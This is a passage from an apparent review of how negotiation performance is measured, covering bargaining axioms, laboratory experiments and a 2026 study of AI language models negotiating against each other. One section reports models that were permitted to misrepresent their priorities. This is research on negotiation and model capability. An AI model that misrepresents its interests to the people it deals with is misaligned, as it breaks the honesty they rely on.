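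Later work supplies conditions that do fix the weights. Peitler shows that the normalised sum is the only rule that meets all of the following:

- Every deal the rule chooses is Pareto optimal.
- Rescaling a party's utility makes no difference to the choice.
- If swapping the parties leaves the possible payoffs unchanged, it also leaves the chosen payoffs unchanged.
- A deal that is best when lotteries are unavailable is still among the best when they are allowed.
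- If two deals are both best, so is any available lottery between them.
- Removing some deals does not change which of the remaining ones are best, provided at least one of the best deals remains and each party's highest possible payoff stays the same.

The proof for two parties starts by rescaling the payoffs so that each party's best is 1. If the only efficient deals give the parties (1, x) or (x, 1), both are best by symmetry. The two conditions on lotteries then make every point on the line between them best, and all these points have the same sum, 1 + x. For any other set of possible payoffs, we can choose x so that this line just touches the set from above. By the last condition, the best deals in the set are those on the line, which have the highest normalised sum.

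Peitler derives the plain sum by dropping the condition on rescaling and strengthening the last condition so that it applies even when a party's highest possible payoff changes. He recommends the plain sum when the units are meaningful, such as when utilities are amounts people would pay. The cap on the seller's earnings shows what the strengthened condition rules out.

Caradonna and Raines call two people's utilities comparable if some change to the world adds the same amount, t, to both, wherever the two people start. Giving each person t more dollars is such a change if each person always values an extra dollar the same. They prove that a planner who compares utilities this way and accepts some standard conditions on social choice must add them up.

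For preferences that follow expected utility theory, the plain sum, the normalised sum and the Nash product can all be written as sums of the parties' gains, and they differ only in the unit used to measure those gains. The Nash product qualifies because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. In its unit, doubling the seller's gain counts as much as doubling the buyer's, whatever the two gains were. When people's preferences are varied enough, every acceptable rule is one of these three or a simple combination of them.

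This narrows the choice of unit considerably but doesn't settle it. Caradonna and Raines say that picking a unit takes further economic or moral considerations, and that their theory does not measure what people feel.

### No neutral measure, and what survives

Clyman showed that every measure of joint performance favours particular divisions in some settings, so no choice of unit or rule is neutral. This gives negotiators who want a high joint score a reason to act against their own interests. Under the plain total, for example, a buyer at (A, E, A) who moved to (A, I, A) would raise the pair's score by 600 points but personally lose 400.

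Theorists had rejected joint profit as a universal measure for this reason. Clyman argues that the same reason rules out every alternative. The Nash product is a good example:

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total | Nash product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, I, E) | 2,600 | 2,600 | 5,200 | 6.76 |
| (A, I, A) | 3,200 | 2,000 | 5,200 | 6.40 |
| (E, E, E) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4.00 |
| (A, E, A) | 3,600 | 1,000 | 4,600 | 3.60 |

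The product ranks the compromise deal above (A, E, A), even though only the compromise is dominated. Someone who wants to reward even divisions may accept that, but it makes the product a misleading measure of whether the pair found the available trades.

The choice of measure matters much less in a symmetric laboratory task. The buyer and the seller of iron and coal have mirror-image priorities and the same range of payoffs. If the experimenter also pays them at the same rate, the full trade with sulfur split evenly has the highest total in money, the highest normalised sum and the highest Nash product. Random assignment to roles also supports using the total. A participant equally likely to be the buyer or the seller expects to earn half of it, so before roles are assigned, anyone who cares only about expected earnings would want it to be as high as possible.

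Even then, a difference in average totals may depend on the exchange rate between the parties' points. Suppose buyers average 2,500 and sellers 2,300 in one condition, and buyers average 2,900 and sellers 2,100 in another. The total is 200 higher in the second condition, but buyers average 400 more there and sellers 200 less. If a seller's point were worth two of a buyer's, the conditions would tie, and if it were worth more, the first would come out ahead. If both averages were higher in the second condition, it would be better at any exchange rate. Researchers should therefore report each role's average and, when the two move in opposite directions, the exchange rate at which the conclusion would reverse.

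### How bargainers treat each other's scales

If agreements depended only on the preferences behind the utilities, rescaling the utilities would not change the agreement bargainers reach. Experimenters have tested this by changing what the same objects are worth to each side.

In a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen, which Roth and Malouf review, ten pairs sat face to face and divided 60 poker chips. Each chip was worth one cent to one person and two cents to the other. Nash's rule predicts 30 chips each, but all ten pairs gave 40 chips to the person whose chips were worth one cent and 20 to the other, so that both earned 40 cents.

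These pairs chose a Pareto optimal division, but a researcher scoring joint profit would have given them a lower score for it. They earned 80 cents together, while giving every chip to the second person would have produced 120. Since the bargain allowed no side payments, the first person had no reason to agree to that division.

One weakness of this design is that it treats money as utility. In a 1979 experiment, Roth and Malouf avoided this assumption by having pairs divide lottery tickets. Someone with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. On a utility scale where winning the prize is 1 and winning nothing is 0, the lottery's utility equals the chance of winning, whatever the person thinks of money. Changing the size of a prize therefore changes only the scale.

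When both prizes were $1, pairs split the tickets evenly. When the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, pairs who saw both prizes gave the person with the smaller prize, on average, about 35 percentage points more of the tickets than the other person. Equal expected winnings would have required a gap of 50 points. Pairs in which each person saw only their own prize still split the tickets almost evenly.

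The second result might mean that people who can't compare prizes ignore scale, as Nash's theory requires, or just that they split equally whatever they can see. To find out which, Roth and Malouf ran a new experiment in which anonymous pairs bargained over chips through computer terminals. In some games each chip for the second player used up two that the first player could have had, so the first could get at most 150 and the second at most 75. Nash's rule predicts 75 chips for the first player and 37.5 for the second. Even when each player knew only the value of their own chips, most pairs agreed on 50 each.

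People therefore split the chips about equally when they could see only chips. When they could also see that one player earned three times as much per chip, they moved most of the way towards splitting the money equally. The player whose chips were worth less then received about 42 more chips than the other on average, compared with about 2 more when each player knew only the value of their own chips.

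People did not maximise the total even when their payoffs had a common unit. In the games with limits of 150 and 75, some pairs knew that both players earned one cent per chip. They could have made 150 cents together by giving the first player everything, but they usually settled for 50 cents each.

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) found the same tendency among 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs the experimenters bought for cash. When every hen laid one egg, about nine in ten pairs agreed on 75 hens each. When one person's hens laid two eggs, the most common agreement gave that person 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned 100 units of money.

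Across the 12 versions of the task, owners received about 16 fewer hens in the agreement for each extra egg per hen, after adjusting for taxes, fallback payoffs and earlier earnings. Navarro and Veszteg reject scale invariance and find that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules predict agreements poorly. An arbitrator might still have good reasons to use either rule, since evidence about what people agree on doesn't establish what they should agree on.

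About 99% of the agreements distributed all 150 hens, so by that standard the bargaining was almost perfectly efficient. It was much less efficient when measured by the pair's total payoff. When one person's hens laid two eggs, the usual agreement was worth 200 units to the pair. They could have earned 270 if the person with ordinary hens had kept only the 30 that each person was guaranteed without a deal.

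## When the points leave out what the parties care about

The pairs who divided the hens may have cared more about equal earnings than about the largest total. If so, a low total understates how well they did by their own standards. Clyman and Tripp (2000), in *Discrepant Values and Measures of Negotiator Performance*, argue more generally that researchers score negotiators on assumed values, which may differ from the ones the negotiators are actually pursuing. The scores can therefore make a good performance look poor or a poor one look good.

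Both errors can occur in the iron and coal task. Suppose each negotiator reports to a boss and would give up 200 to avoid the embarrassment of having given the other side its best price on any commodity.

| Deal | Each party's payoff in the table | Worth to each party after embarrassment | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, I, E) | 2,600 | 2,400 | 100% |
| (B, H, E) | 2,450 | 2,450 | 75% |

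A pair that signs (B, H, E) has reached a Pareto optimal deal by its own values. Once those values are counted, each of the five deals that dominate it in the payoff table would leave at least one party with less than 2,450. The experimenter still marks the pair down, and gives a perfect score to another pair with the same values that signs (A, I, E), which both parties like less than (B, H, E).

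A training course that moved people from (B, H, E) to (A, I, E) would therefore look like a success. Clyman and Tripp warn that experimenters can find an effect that isn't there (a Type I error) or miss one that is (a Type II error).

### Equal earnings

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, tested how much people will give up for equality. They had 112 people in Norwich bargain for money with changing, anonymous partners. Each pair had two minutes to chat and choose one of two or three possible deals, and earned nothing if they failed to agree. In six of the 22 games, one unequal deal gave the first person 40 points and the second 120, another reversed those amounts, and the equal deal's payoff varied from game to game.

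| Equal deal | Total | Chose the equal deal | Chose an unequal deal (total 160) | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 each | 160 | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| 70 each | 140 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 60 each | 120 | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| 50 each | 100 | 46% | 43% | 11% |
| 40 each | 80 | 4% | 85% | 11% |
| 30 each | 60 | 7% | 80% | 13% |

Most pairs accepted a smaller total to get an equal deal when that deal gave each person 60 or 70. Hardly any did so when it gave each person 40 and an unequal deal would have let one person earn 80 more without reducing the other's payoff. Across all 22 games, 37% of the 1,224 pairings ended in an equal deal, 57% in an unequal one and 6% in no agreement.

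The choice of 60 each does not prove that people value equality. Someone who would otherwise get 40 prefers 60 out of self-interest, and the pairs could not transfer money to make up the difference. The games with a single unequal deal are more informative. When pairs chose between 50 each and a fixed 40–120 split, 59% took the split, so one person gave up 10 points and the other gained 70. The person who gave up points may have been generous, cared about the total, or feared ending up with nothing. When the unequal deal gave one person 60 and the other 240, so that both earned more than 50, none of the 56 pairs chose equality and 55 took the unequal deal.

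In the games where the equal deal was dominated in money, at most 9% of pairs chose it. Few people, then, will give up their own money just to be equal, so a researcher who worries about fairness can trust a check for dominated deals more than the total.

Some pairs were also fair to each other in a way that the final payoffs don't show. In a quarter of the games that offered two unequal deals, one favoring each person, the pair played rock-paper-scissors by chat to decide who would get the larger share. Nearly half of the unequal agreements in these games were reached this way. When the shares were 40 and 120, each person could expect 80 on average before playing, even though the final split was unequal.

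### How the negotiation felt

In O. Henry's story *The Gift of the Magi*, a husband and wife each sell their most prized possession to buy the other a present, but each present is useless without the possession its recipient sold. A payoff table would record a loss for both. *What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) uses the story to introduce "subjective value", its term for the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation.

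They first asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what had mattered to them in recent negotiations. Half did not mention the tangible terms at all. The researchers coded the answers into 20 categories, asked negotiation scholars to group them, and used the groups to write a survey with four questions on each of four subjects:

- the outcome, including satisfaction with the terms
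- the self, including saving face and living up to one's own standards
- the process, including being listened to
- the relationship, including trust and a good foundation for the future

In a test of the survey, 104 business students negotiated a fictional sale of recycling equipment. Their feelings about the outcome correlated at only .25 with the points they had earned, and their feelings about the survey's other three topics did not correlate significantly with points. Weeks later, the students rated their earlier counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grades. Those who had reported higher subjective value were keener to work with the same person again, but the points they had earned made no difference.

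The correlation of .25 could mean that the students wanted things other than points, or that they couldn't tell how well they had done. Curhan and colleagues emphasise the second explanation, which doesn't support the claim that points measure the wrong thing. The teammate ratings are better evidence for that claim, because they show that people took something from the negotiation that the points missed and that mattered to a later decision. But the researchers used each student's own points. A student can raise those by taking more from the other side, so the results don't show how closely a pair's total follows both members' feelings.

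Researchers can't fix the omission by adding the survey scores to the points, because they have no basis for deciding how many points a step on a seven-point scale is worth. They can report the two side by side, which is especially useful when a treatment raises one and lowers the other. Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators who raised their aspirations or focused on them earned more points but felt less satisfied.

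### Work done after signing

Most experiments end when the parties sign. Even New Recruit, the simulated job offer, ends there, although an employer gets most of the value of a hire from the work that follows. In *Getting to less*, Hart and Schweitzer (2020) had people do the work after they negotiated.

In their first study, 211 participants played employees, and an assistant following a script played the employer. Some participants negotiated their wage with the employer, who opened at 150 points and stopped at 250, while others were told that they would get 250. All participants then had up to seven minutes to count how often the letter "e" appeared in strings of letters. Their pay was fixed, but they believed that each correct answer earned the employer 5 points.

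Participants who had negotiated got 24.7 strings right on average, compared with 34.2 for the others. The employer would have lost 47.5 points from this difference, about a fifth of the wage. A researcher who scored the agreements when they were signed would have missed this loss, because the wages were nearly the same.

The pattern also held when the contract had three issues and room for trades. Both groups received the same final terms, but those who had negotiated completed 23.9 strings and those who hadn't completed 29.6. The negotiators liked the process better and felt more powerful, but they also saw more conflict between themselves and the employer. Hart and Schweitzer conclude that this perceived conflict reduced their effort. However, participants rated the conflict after working, so some who had done little may have justified it by describing the employer as an opponent.

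The employer's loss also overstates the loss to the pair, because participants could stop early, and those who did less of the tedious letter counting gained some free time. The effect was probably larger than it would be in many jobs, because good work brought the employees no benefit and the scripted employers could be curt. In a supplementary study, friendlier tactics reduced the harm.

That last result matters most for research on joint gains because such studies usually compare different ways of negotiating, whereas Hart and Schweitzer mainly compared negotiating with not negotiating. If friendly and curt negotiators sign identical contracts but get different amounts of work afterwards, their equal totals at signing are misleading.

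### People who keep the worse deal

If points leave out something important, we would expect people to sometimes refuse a deal that gives both sides more points. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) found that users of Inspire, the web-based system with the bicycle-parts scenario, often passed up the chance to look for such a deal. Of 528 people who reached a usable agreement, 318 had one that was inefficient according to their own stated preferences. Inspire offered each of them up to five efficient alternatives and guaranteed that they could do no worse than their existing deal. Only 66 (21%) tried to improve it, and 26 of those still did not choose an efficient deal.

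Kersten and Noronha suggest several reasons why sensible people might do this, using their invented negotiation between a union and an employer:

- The scores may be less precise than they look. The employer's team cannot say whether it would trade salary against production at exactly the rate the analyst has calculated.
- Reopening the talks may endanger what the parties have already won.
- The time and effort may be better spent on other problems.
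- The parties may care about things that nobody has included in the model.

Fear of losing the original deal is a poor explanation for the refusals in Inspire, where that could not happen, though some users may not have believed this. Imprecise scores are a more plausible explanation, particularly if users' preferences had changed since they stated them. If imprecision were the reason, people should refuse small improvements more often than large ones, but Cray and Kersten do not report how large the improvements were. They do report that 65% of those who declined to continue had found the scores extremely or very useful, compared with 60% of those who continued, so general distrust of the scores does not seem to separate the two groups.

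The effort involved probably explains much of why users didn't continue. Many had finished an exercise and had little to gain from going on. By contrast, most pairs in the web-domain experiment accepted a replacement when an AI drafted it for them. But Inspire users who had made more offers were more likely to continue, which complicates this explanation, although they may have been keener from the start. How friendly users found the other person made no difference to whether they continued.

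Only the last reason on the list matters for Clyman and Tripp's objection, and it is the hardest to test. If a researcher explains every refusal by some value missing from the model, no deal that people choose to keep can count as inefficient. The explanation becomes useful when people can name the missing value, or when the researcher predicts who will refuse because of it. The Inspire figures alone do not show that users thought their original deals were better, because someone can prefer a new deal and still not want to spend more time negotiating it.

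### When one issue changes the value of another

A payoff table can include everything the parties care about and still give the wrong total, because it lists a separate value for each issue. Suppose a clinic is negotiating with a supplier over a scanner and a staff training course. The scanner alone is worth $20,000 to the clinic, which could only resell it, and the course alone is worth nothing, but together they are worth $100,000. The scanner costs the supplier $50,000 to provide, and the course $10,000.

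An analyst who asks the clinic about each item separately will record values of $20,000 and zero, then add them up. The price cancels out of the total because the clinic pays what the supplier receives.

| Deal | Clinic's value, item by item | Clinic's actual value | Supplier's cost | Total as scored | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner only | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | −30,000 | −30,000 |
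| Course only | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Both | 20,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | −40,000 | +40,000 |

No sale ranks first under the item-by-item score, and the sale of both items ranks last. Yet if the clinic buys both for $80,000, each side gains $20,000. Asking instead what each item would add for a clinic that already had the other overstates their value. The answers are $100,000 for the scanner and $80,000 for the course, which add up to $180,000, but the two together are worth only $100,000 to the clinic.

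Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, describe a standard way to model such preferences. Let x_i be 1 if the deal includes item i and 0 if it does not. The value of a deal is then

U(x) = Σ α_i x_i + Σ α_ij x_i x_j + Σ α_ijk x_i x_j x_k + …

with each pair or larger group counted once. The first sum is ordinary additive utility. Each α_ij is the extra value of having items i and j together, and it is negative if one makes the other less useful, as a second scanner might. The clinic's value, in thousands of dollars, is

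U = 20 x_scanner + 0 x_course + 80 x_scanner x_course

Robu and Klein call a utility function k-additive if the largest group of items with its own term has k members. The clinic's function is 2-additive.

With terms like these, an analyst can no longer find the best deal by choosing the best level on each issue separately. Twenty-one yes-or-no issues allow 2,097,152 deals. To shorten the search, Robu and Klein draw a graph with a point for each issue and a line between any two that affect each other's value. Suppose the graph has two clusters of ten issues, connected only through the remaining issue. A computer can set that issue to "yes", find the best combination in each cluster separately, repeat the search with "no", and keep the better result. This takes 2 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 4,096 evaluations. The method saves much less when most issues affect most others, because no small set of issues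 separates the rest into clusters.

The search also needs the α values, and for someone studying real negotiators, finding them is harder than running the search. A hundred issues have 4,950 pairs, before counting larger groups. For a handful of issues, it is simpler to ask each party to rank a few complete packages and check whether the item-by-item scores predict the ranking. The clinic would rank the package with both items far above the scanner alone, even though its separate scores would rate the two packages equally.

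### What paying strangers for points achieves

Experimenters have a good answer to much of this criticism. They can pay participants for their points, so that they have a reason to care about them. They can pair strangers, who have no friendship to protect, and give them nothing to do together afterwards. The payoff table also makes the issues additive by design.

This narrows the gap between the points and what the parties care about, but doesn't close it. Galeotti and colleagues did pay strangers, and people still brought up fairness or equality in about one game in six. The researchers point out that a deal can be efficient in money but not in what people prefer. Bargaining results alone determined the course grades of the business students who took the subjective value survey, yet their points did not predict whom they wanted to work with later.

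Leaving a concern out of the points matters less when a researcher only compares two conditions and people in both share that concern. If both groups care equally about saving face, their totals may fall short by similar amounts. The comparison is more likely to mislead when the treatment changes what people want. Friends may accept a smaller total to keep things even, and a researcher who compares them with strangers could wrongly conclude that friends are worse at finding trades. Randomly deciding who negotiates with a friend would not help, because the friendship itself changes their goals. A symmetric task helps with this particular problem. In the iron and coal task, (A, I, E) gives both parties the same payoff and also has the highest total, so people who want equality need not give up points for it.

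Payment and anonymity also make the experiment less like a negotiation between colleagues, or between a homeowner and a builder. If a method raises the total among paid strangers, that is good evidence that it helps people find trades, but weaker evidence that colleagues who use it will be better off a month later. To support the second claim, a researcher should measure subjective value as well as the total and have participants carry out what they agreed, which took at most seven minutes in Hart and Schweitzer's first study.

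## When the parties misjudge each other's interests

Paying people for their points gives them a reason to look for good trades, but they still have to work out what the other side wants. Psychologists have concentrated on two mistakes people make in doing this. In the fixed-sum error, negotiators assume that the other side has the same priorities as they do, so they miss trades between issues. In the incompatibility error, they assume that the other side wants the opposite result on an issue where both want the same one. Either mistake can lower the total, but a researcher can't tell from the total alone whether a pair made a mistake, or which one.

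### What each mistake looks like

Suppose the buyer in the iron and coal task knows nothing about the seller's payoffs. The simplest guess is that they are the buyer's own payoffs in reverse order.

| Commodity | Buyer's payoff at A | Buyer's guess of the seller's payoff at I | Seller's actual payoff at I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Coal | 800 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Sulfur | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

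If the guess were right, the two parties' payoffs would add up to 4,000 for each of the 729 deals, and they could not both gain by trading concessions. The guess is right about sulfur, but a buyer who believes it will expect the seller to resist hardest on iron, where the seller has the least to lose.

This is a reasonable first guess for someone with no information, but it becomes harmful when people hold on to it while they bargain. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, repeats the American congressman Floyd Spence's argument that the Soviets would accept only an arms treaty in their own interest, and that such a treaty could not be in America's. Anyone who thinks like this will treat the other side's agreement as a sign that something is wrong with the deal.

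Bazerman also describes a 1990 study in which Ross and Stillinger asked people to judge an arms reduction proposal. When people thought it came from the Soviet leader, Gorbachev, 56% said it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union. When they thought it came from President Reagan, only 27% said it favoured the Soviet Union. Some of this gap may not be a mistake, because who makes a proposal is some evidence of whom it helps. But negotiators who undervalue whatever the other side offers will be slow to notice an offer that suits both.

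The incompatibility error can occur only on a compatible issue, and the iron and coal task has none. Suppose the parties must also choose a delivery date, again from nine levels, and both want the earliest. Each party's payoff falls in equal steps from 900 at A, the earliest date, to 450 at E and nothing at I. A buyer who assumes that the seller wants to deliver late will expect to make a concession for an early date, and may offer E, the middle date, as a fair compromise. If the seller makes the same assumption about the buyer, they settle on E and each earns 450 less than at A.

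### Asking negotiators to fill in the other side's table

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, ran two studies to find out whether misjudging the other side leads to poor deals. According to *To Err is Human*, Drake's (1995) dissertation on culture and negotiation, they had 180 people negotiate the sale of a car, with four issues (financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate) and five options for each. Financing and delivery were worth more to one side, and colour and tax to the other.

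Participants made 20 estimates at the start, after five minutes and at the end, guessing what the other side would earn from each option on each issue. People who made the fixed-sum error tended to give their own payoffs in reverse. If a seller could earn from nothing to $4,000 on financing, she would guess that the buyer's payoffs ran from $4,000 to nothing in the same steps. People who had begun to see the other side's priorities gave estimates that differed from this reversed pattern.

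Most participants began by expecting their interests to be completely opposed. Those who learned otherwise mostly did so within the first few minutes, and early learners earned more than late ones. Drake adds that the early learners had shared information about their priorities, while people who kept the fixed-sum assumption made more demands and used more pressure.

In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie found the same assumption in negotiators' answers on rating scales and in what they said when they thought aloud. This suggests that the assumption doesn't appear only because a form asking for 20 numbers might encourage people to copy their own.

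It is harder to show that the assumption caused the poor deals, because people who share information may also be more cooperative or better at bargaining in other ways. Estimates made at the end are especially weak evidence, because negotiators can infer the other side's interests from the deal. A buyer who reached (A, I, E) by trying out packages could work out afterwards that the seller must care about coal. The five-minute estimates are more useful because most of the bargaining was still to come, although the question may have started people thinking about the other side's interests.

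#### Missed shared interests

Thompson and Hastie also found that a substantial number of negotiators failed to notice when they wanted the same thing. Bazerman reports that in one of Thompson's simulations, where two of the eight issues were compatible, 39% of pairs failed to agree on the result both preferred on at least one of the two. Some of those who did agree on it believed they had beaten the other side. They too had misjudged the other side but lost no points by it, so parties can get a perfect score without understanding each other.

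According to Thompson and Hastie, the two errors appear unrelated. Someone can learn that the seller cares most about coal and still believe the seller wants to deliver late.

Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, combined the results of 32 experiments in which the parties had compatible interests. They found that people commonly settled for a deal that was worse for both sides than another they could easily have reached. They use the term "lose-lose effect" for both misjudging the other side's interests and reaching a deal that fails to make use of shared ones. But they also report that people sometimes settle for less even when they know their interests are compatible, so the number of lose-lose agreements is not a reliable measure of misunderstanding.

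### Opposite mistakes with the same total

Adding the delivery date to the iron and coal task raises the best total from 5,200 to 7,000 and the compromise total from 4,000 to 4,900. The fourth letter in each agreement gives the delivery date. For example, one pair might sign (A, I, E, E) and another (D, F, E, A).

| | (A, I, E, E) | (D, F, E, A) |
|---|---|---|
| Iron, coal and sulfur | 5,200 | 4,300 |
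| Delivery date | 900 | 1,800 |
| Total | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| Buyer's payoff | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| Seller's payoff | 3,050 | 3,050 |

The pair that signed (A, I, E, E) made the best possible trade between iron and coal but settled on a middle date, even though both sides wanted the same one. The pair that signed (D, F, E, A) chose the best date but stopped three steps short of the best level on both iron and coal.

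Both pairs have a realised share of 57%, and all four people earned 3,050. Any measure calculated only from the two payoffs is therefore the same for both pairs, including the number of deals that dominate the signed one, the distance from the efficient frontier and the Nash product. Yet the pairs need different advice. The negotiators in one pair should have asked which date the other side preferred, and those in the second pair should have asked which commodity mattered most.

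In Thompson's (1992) *A method for examining learning in negotiation*, people negotiated three times with a computer that they believed was another participant. With experience, they got better at logrolling but worse at recognising compatible issues. Receiving a full account of the opponent's interests after each round reduced the decline in recognising compatible issues but made no difference to logrolling.

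A single total would have combined these two trends. In the iron and coal task, a group that gained 300 points by trading better and lost 300 on the delivery date would appear to have learned nothing. Whether a group's total rose or fell would depend on how many points the experimenter had assigned to each kind of issue. Thompson's participants may have learned that progress comes from conceding something, and then conceded on issues where they didn't need to.

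### Testing language models on both

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of deals and each side's knowledge of the other in 160 negotiations between AI language models. The negotiations used 40 generated scenarios about a job offer or a supplier contract, each with five issues and five possible levels per issue. Each side could earn up to 100 points and had a reservation value of 30% of its maximum. Two issues were integrative, one was distributive, one was compatible, and the last mattered little to either side. Each scenario had only 3,125 possible packages, so a computer could check them all to find the highest total and every Pareto optimal deal.

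Models from two families negotiated each scenario four times. The researchers swapped which family played which side, and either told the models to describe their priorities truthfully or told them they could misrepresent those priorities.

The models reached agreement 96.2% of the time, after about six turns on average. Their conversations looked competent, but a comparison with chance shows that their deals were poor.

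| | Deals the models made | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best level on the compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |

#### The random-deal baseline

Li and colleagues calculated the second column by averaging over every package that both sides would accept, given their reservation values. The result is what a pair could expect if it picked one of those packages at random.

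The models captured almost 80% of the joint value available, but random acceptable deals captured 76%, so the first figure alone makes the models' performance look better than it was. Compared with the baseline for its own scenario, the models' average deal lost 3.7 percentage points less (95% interval 2.4 to 5.1), which is about 15% of the distance from a random acceptable deal to the best one. On the compatible issue and on Pareto optimality, the researchers could not distinguish the models from chance.

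The models' 23% success rate does not mean that they chose at random. Two negotiators who always settled on the middle level would never reach the best level on a compatible issue, so they would do worse than chance. The 23% could therefore have come from some pairs that noticed the shared interest and many that compromised. For this reason, the compromise deal would have been a useful second baseline, but Li and colleagues do not report it.

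#### Changing only the reader's own payoffs

To find out why the deals were poor, Li and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts and one negotiator's private payoff table, and asked it to report what the other side wanted. It identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five issues. It recognised the compatible issue in only 36.9% of cases, and its estimate of the other side's reservation value was off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100.

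The researchers then changed only the reader's own payoffs. The reader now played an outsider with a stake in similar deals, because a negotiator with a new payoff table might have been confused by its own earlier moves. The outsider's priorities matched those of the party it had to describe in one version and opposed them in the other. The transcript was the same in both, so a reader that relied only on it would have given the same answers.

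| Reader's own priorities | Top priority correct | Compatible issue recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the party's | 66.6% | 34.1% |
| Opposed to the party's | 51.6% | 35.3% |

The reader was 15.0 percentage points more accurate about the other side's top priority when its own priorities happened to match (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). It evidently used its own payoffs to guess what it could not infer from the conversation. People who make the fixed-sum error similarly assume that the other side ranks the issues as they do.

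Other changes had less effect. Rewriting the party's messages in a firmer or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points. Calling the party senior or junior did not change how often the reader identified its top priority, although the reader expected a senior negotiator to hold out for about one point more.

The reader's payoffs made almost no difference to whether it recognised the compatible issue. That fits Thompson and Hastie's finding that the two errors are separate. To spot a shared interest, the reader has to know which result someone wants, not just how much they care about the issue.

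Li and colleagues put more weight on another comparison. They asked each side what it thought the other believed about its priorities. The answers matched the other side's stated beliefs 72.5% of the time, though those beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that the models track the conversation better than they track the other side's actual priorities. But a single model answered the questions for both sides, which may explain some of the agreement.

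#### Did better-informed pairs make better deals?

Li and colleagues split the 154 agreements at the median according to how accurately the reader described the two parties.

| | More accurate | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value lost | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Best level on the compatible issue reached | 26.7% | 18.8% |

Someone who saw only the totals could hardly have told these groups apart. Results on the compatible issue distinguished them better, as we might expect, because a pair that knows both sides want the same level has little left to negotiate on that issue. To benefit from knowing each other's priorities, a pair still has to put together a package and agree on how to share the gain.

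The evidence is weak, however. Calculating from the percentages, 24 of 90 pairs in the more accurate group reached the best level on the compatible issue, compared with 12 of 64 in the less accurate group, a difference that could easily be chance. Li and colleagues present the difference only as a description, since they measured accuracy after the deals were done.

A more basic problem with the accuracy scores is that one model answered all 2,880 questions about the transcripts, although two families of models had negotiated. The scores therefore measure how much that model could learn from a conversation, and the negotiators themselves may have understood more or less. Pairs that stated their priorities plainly would have counted as well informed, whether or not they had listened to each other, because their transcripts would have been easier to read. The finding that negotiators did no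 better than outsiders (51.2% against 53.8%) also shows little about the value of taking part, because the same model read the same text in both cases.

The poor deals do not depend on any of this. But they come from two families of models in artificial scenarios with one format, so they do not show how often people or other models would make the same mistakes.

### The same shortfall without a misunderstanding

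A pair can also reach 6,100 when both parties know the whole payoff table. Suppose a strong buyer insists on (A, C, A, A), which earns the buyer 4,700 and the seller 1,400. They miss most of the possible trade between iron and coal because the buyer won't pay more for coal.

Separate scores for each type of issue would not distinguish this pair from the one that signed (D, F, E, A), because both pairs gained 300 of the 1,200 available from trading and everything available from the delivery date. Checking for dominated deals does distinguish them here. Both parties to (D, F, E, A) would be better off with (A, I, E, A), while no deal dominates (A, C, A, A).

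#### Hiding a shared interest

Negotiators can also miss a shared interest because one of them hides it. In *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) studied people who pretended to disagree on an issue where both sides wanted the same result, so that they could "give way" and ask for something in return. Participants did this in 28% of negotiations. Some lied about what they wanted, and others kept quiet when the other side offered it. The tactic was more common when negotiators cared mainly about their own results, and less common when both sides had realised that they wanted the same thing.

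Suppose the parties have provisionally agreed on (A, I, E, E), worth 3,050 to each. The seller claims to need a late delivery date but offers the earliest one if the buyer gives up two levels on sulfur.

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, I, E, E), the provisional deal | 3,050 | 3,050 | 6,100 |
| (A, I, G, A), if the bluff works | 3,200 | 3,800 | 7,000 |
| (A, I, E, A), if both are open | 3,500 | 3,500 | 7,000 |

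If the buyer refuses, the pair's total stays at 6,100, the same as for a pair that misunderstood each other's interests. If the buyer accepts, the total is the highest possible, even though the buyer gave up 300 for something the seller wanted to give away.

Li and colleagues found that models free to misrepresent their priorities lost 21.6% of the joint value, compared with 19.5% for models told to be truthful, a difference that was not statistically clear (95% interval −0.8 to 4.8 percentage points). They reasonably conclude that deception was not the main cause of the poor deals. But the totals do not show how much deception took place, because a bluff can succeed without lowering them. An honest negotiator can also leave a shared interest unmentioned.

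#### Reasons for saying little

Yang and Nyarko distinguish negotiators who share little information because they fear exploitation from those who cannot process everything a complicated deal involves or do not fully understand their own interests. A mediator who talks to each side privately may help with all of these problems, so a better deal after mediation doesn't show which one had prevented it earlier.

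Experiments have given mixed results on whether negotiators lose by being open. In Thompson (1991), *Information exchange in negotiation*, people who told the other side about their interests earned no less as a result, and joint outcomes rose even when only one person gave or asked for information. In two experiments in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations*, however, people who revealed their preferences did worse. The effect probably depends on what they reveal. A buyer who says that iron matters more than coal helps the other side see a possible trade, while one who admits that it would accept 1,500 invites the seller to offer 1,500.

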